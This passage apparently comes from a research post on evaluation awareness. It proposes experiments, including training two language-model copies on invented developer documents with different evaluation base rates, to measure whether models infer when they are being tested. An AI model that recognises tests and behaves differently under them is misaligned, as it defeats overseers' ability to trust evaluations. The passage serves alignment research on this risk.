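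A richer toy environment could narrow the difference. The agent could watch recordings of other agents' episodes and earn points for identifying which were evaluations. It would then have to distinguish "that was a test" from "this is a test", although it would still learn both from reward.

A language model could make a better test subject. An experimenter could train two copies of it on invented documents about its developer, which describe the banner and say how often the developer runs evaluations. The first copy's documents would say that half of all conversations are evaluations, and the second copy's would say that one in a hundred is. If the copies believed the documents, the reading after a banner should be 0.95 for the first and 0.17 for the second, even though neither had ever received a reward that depended on the answer. A smaller difference would be hard to interpret, because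 both copies would also have picked up ideas from their original training about how often developers test their models, and nobody can compute how much weight those ideas should get.
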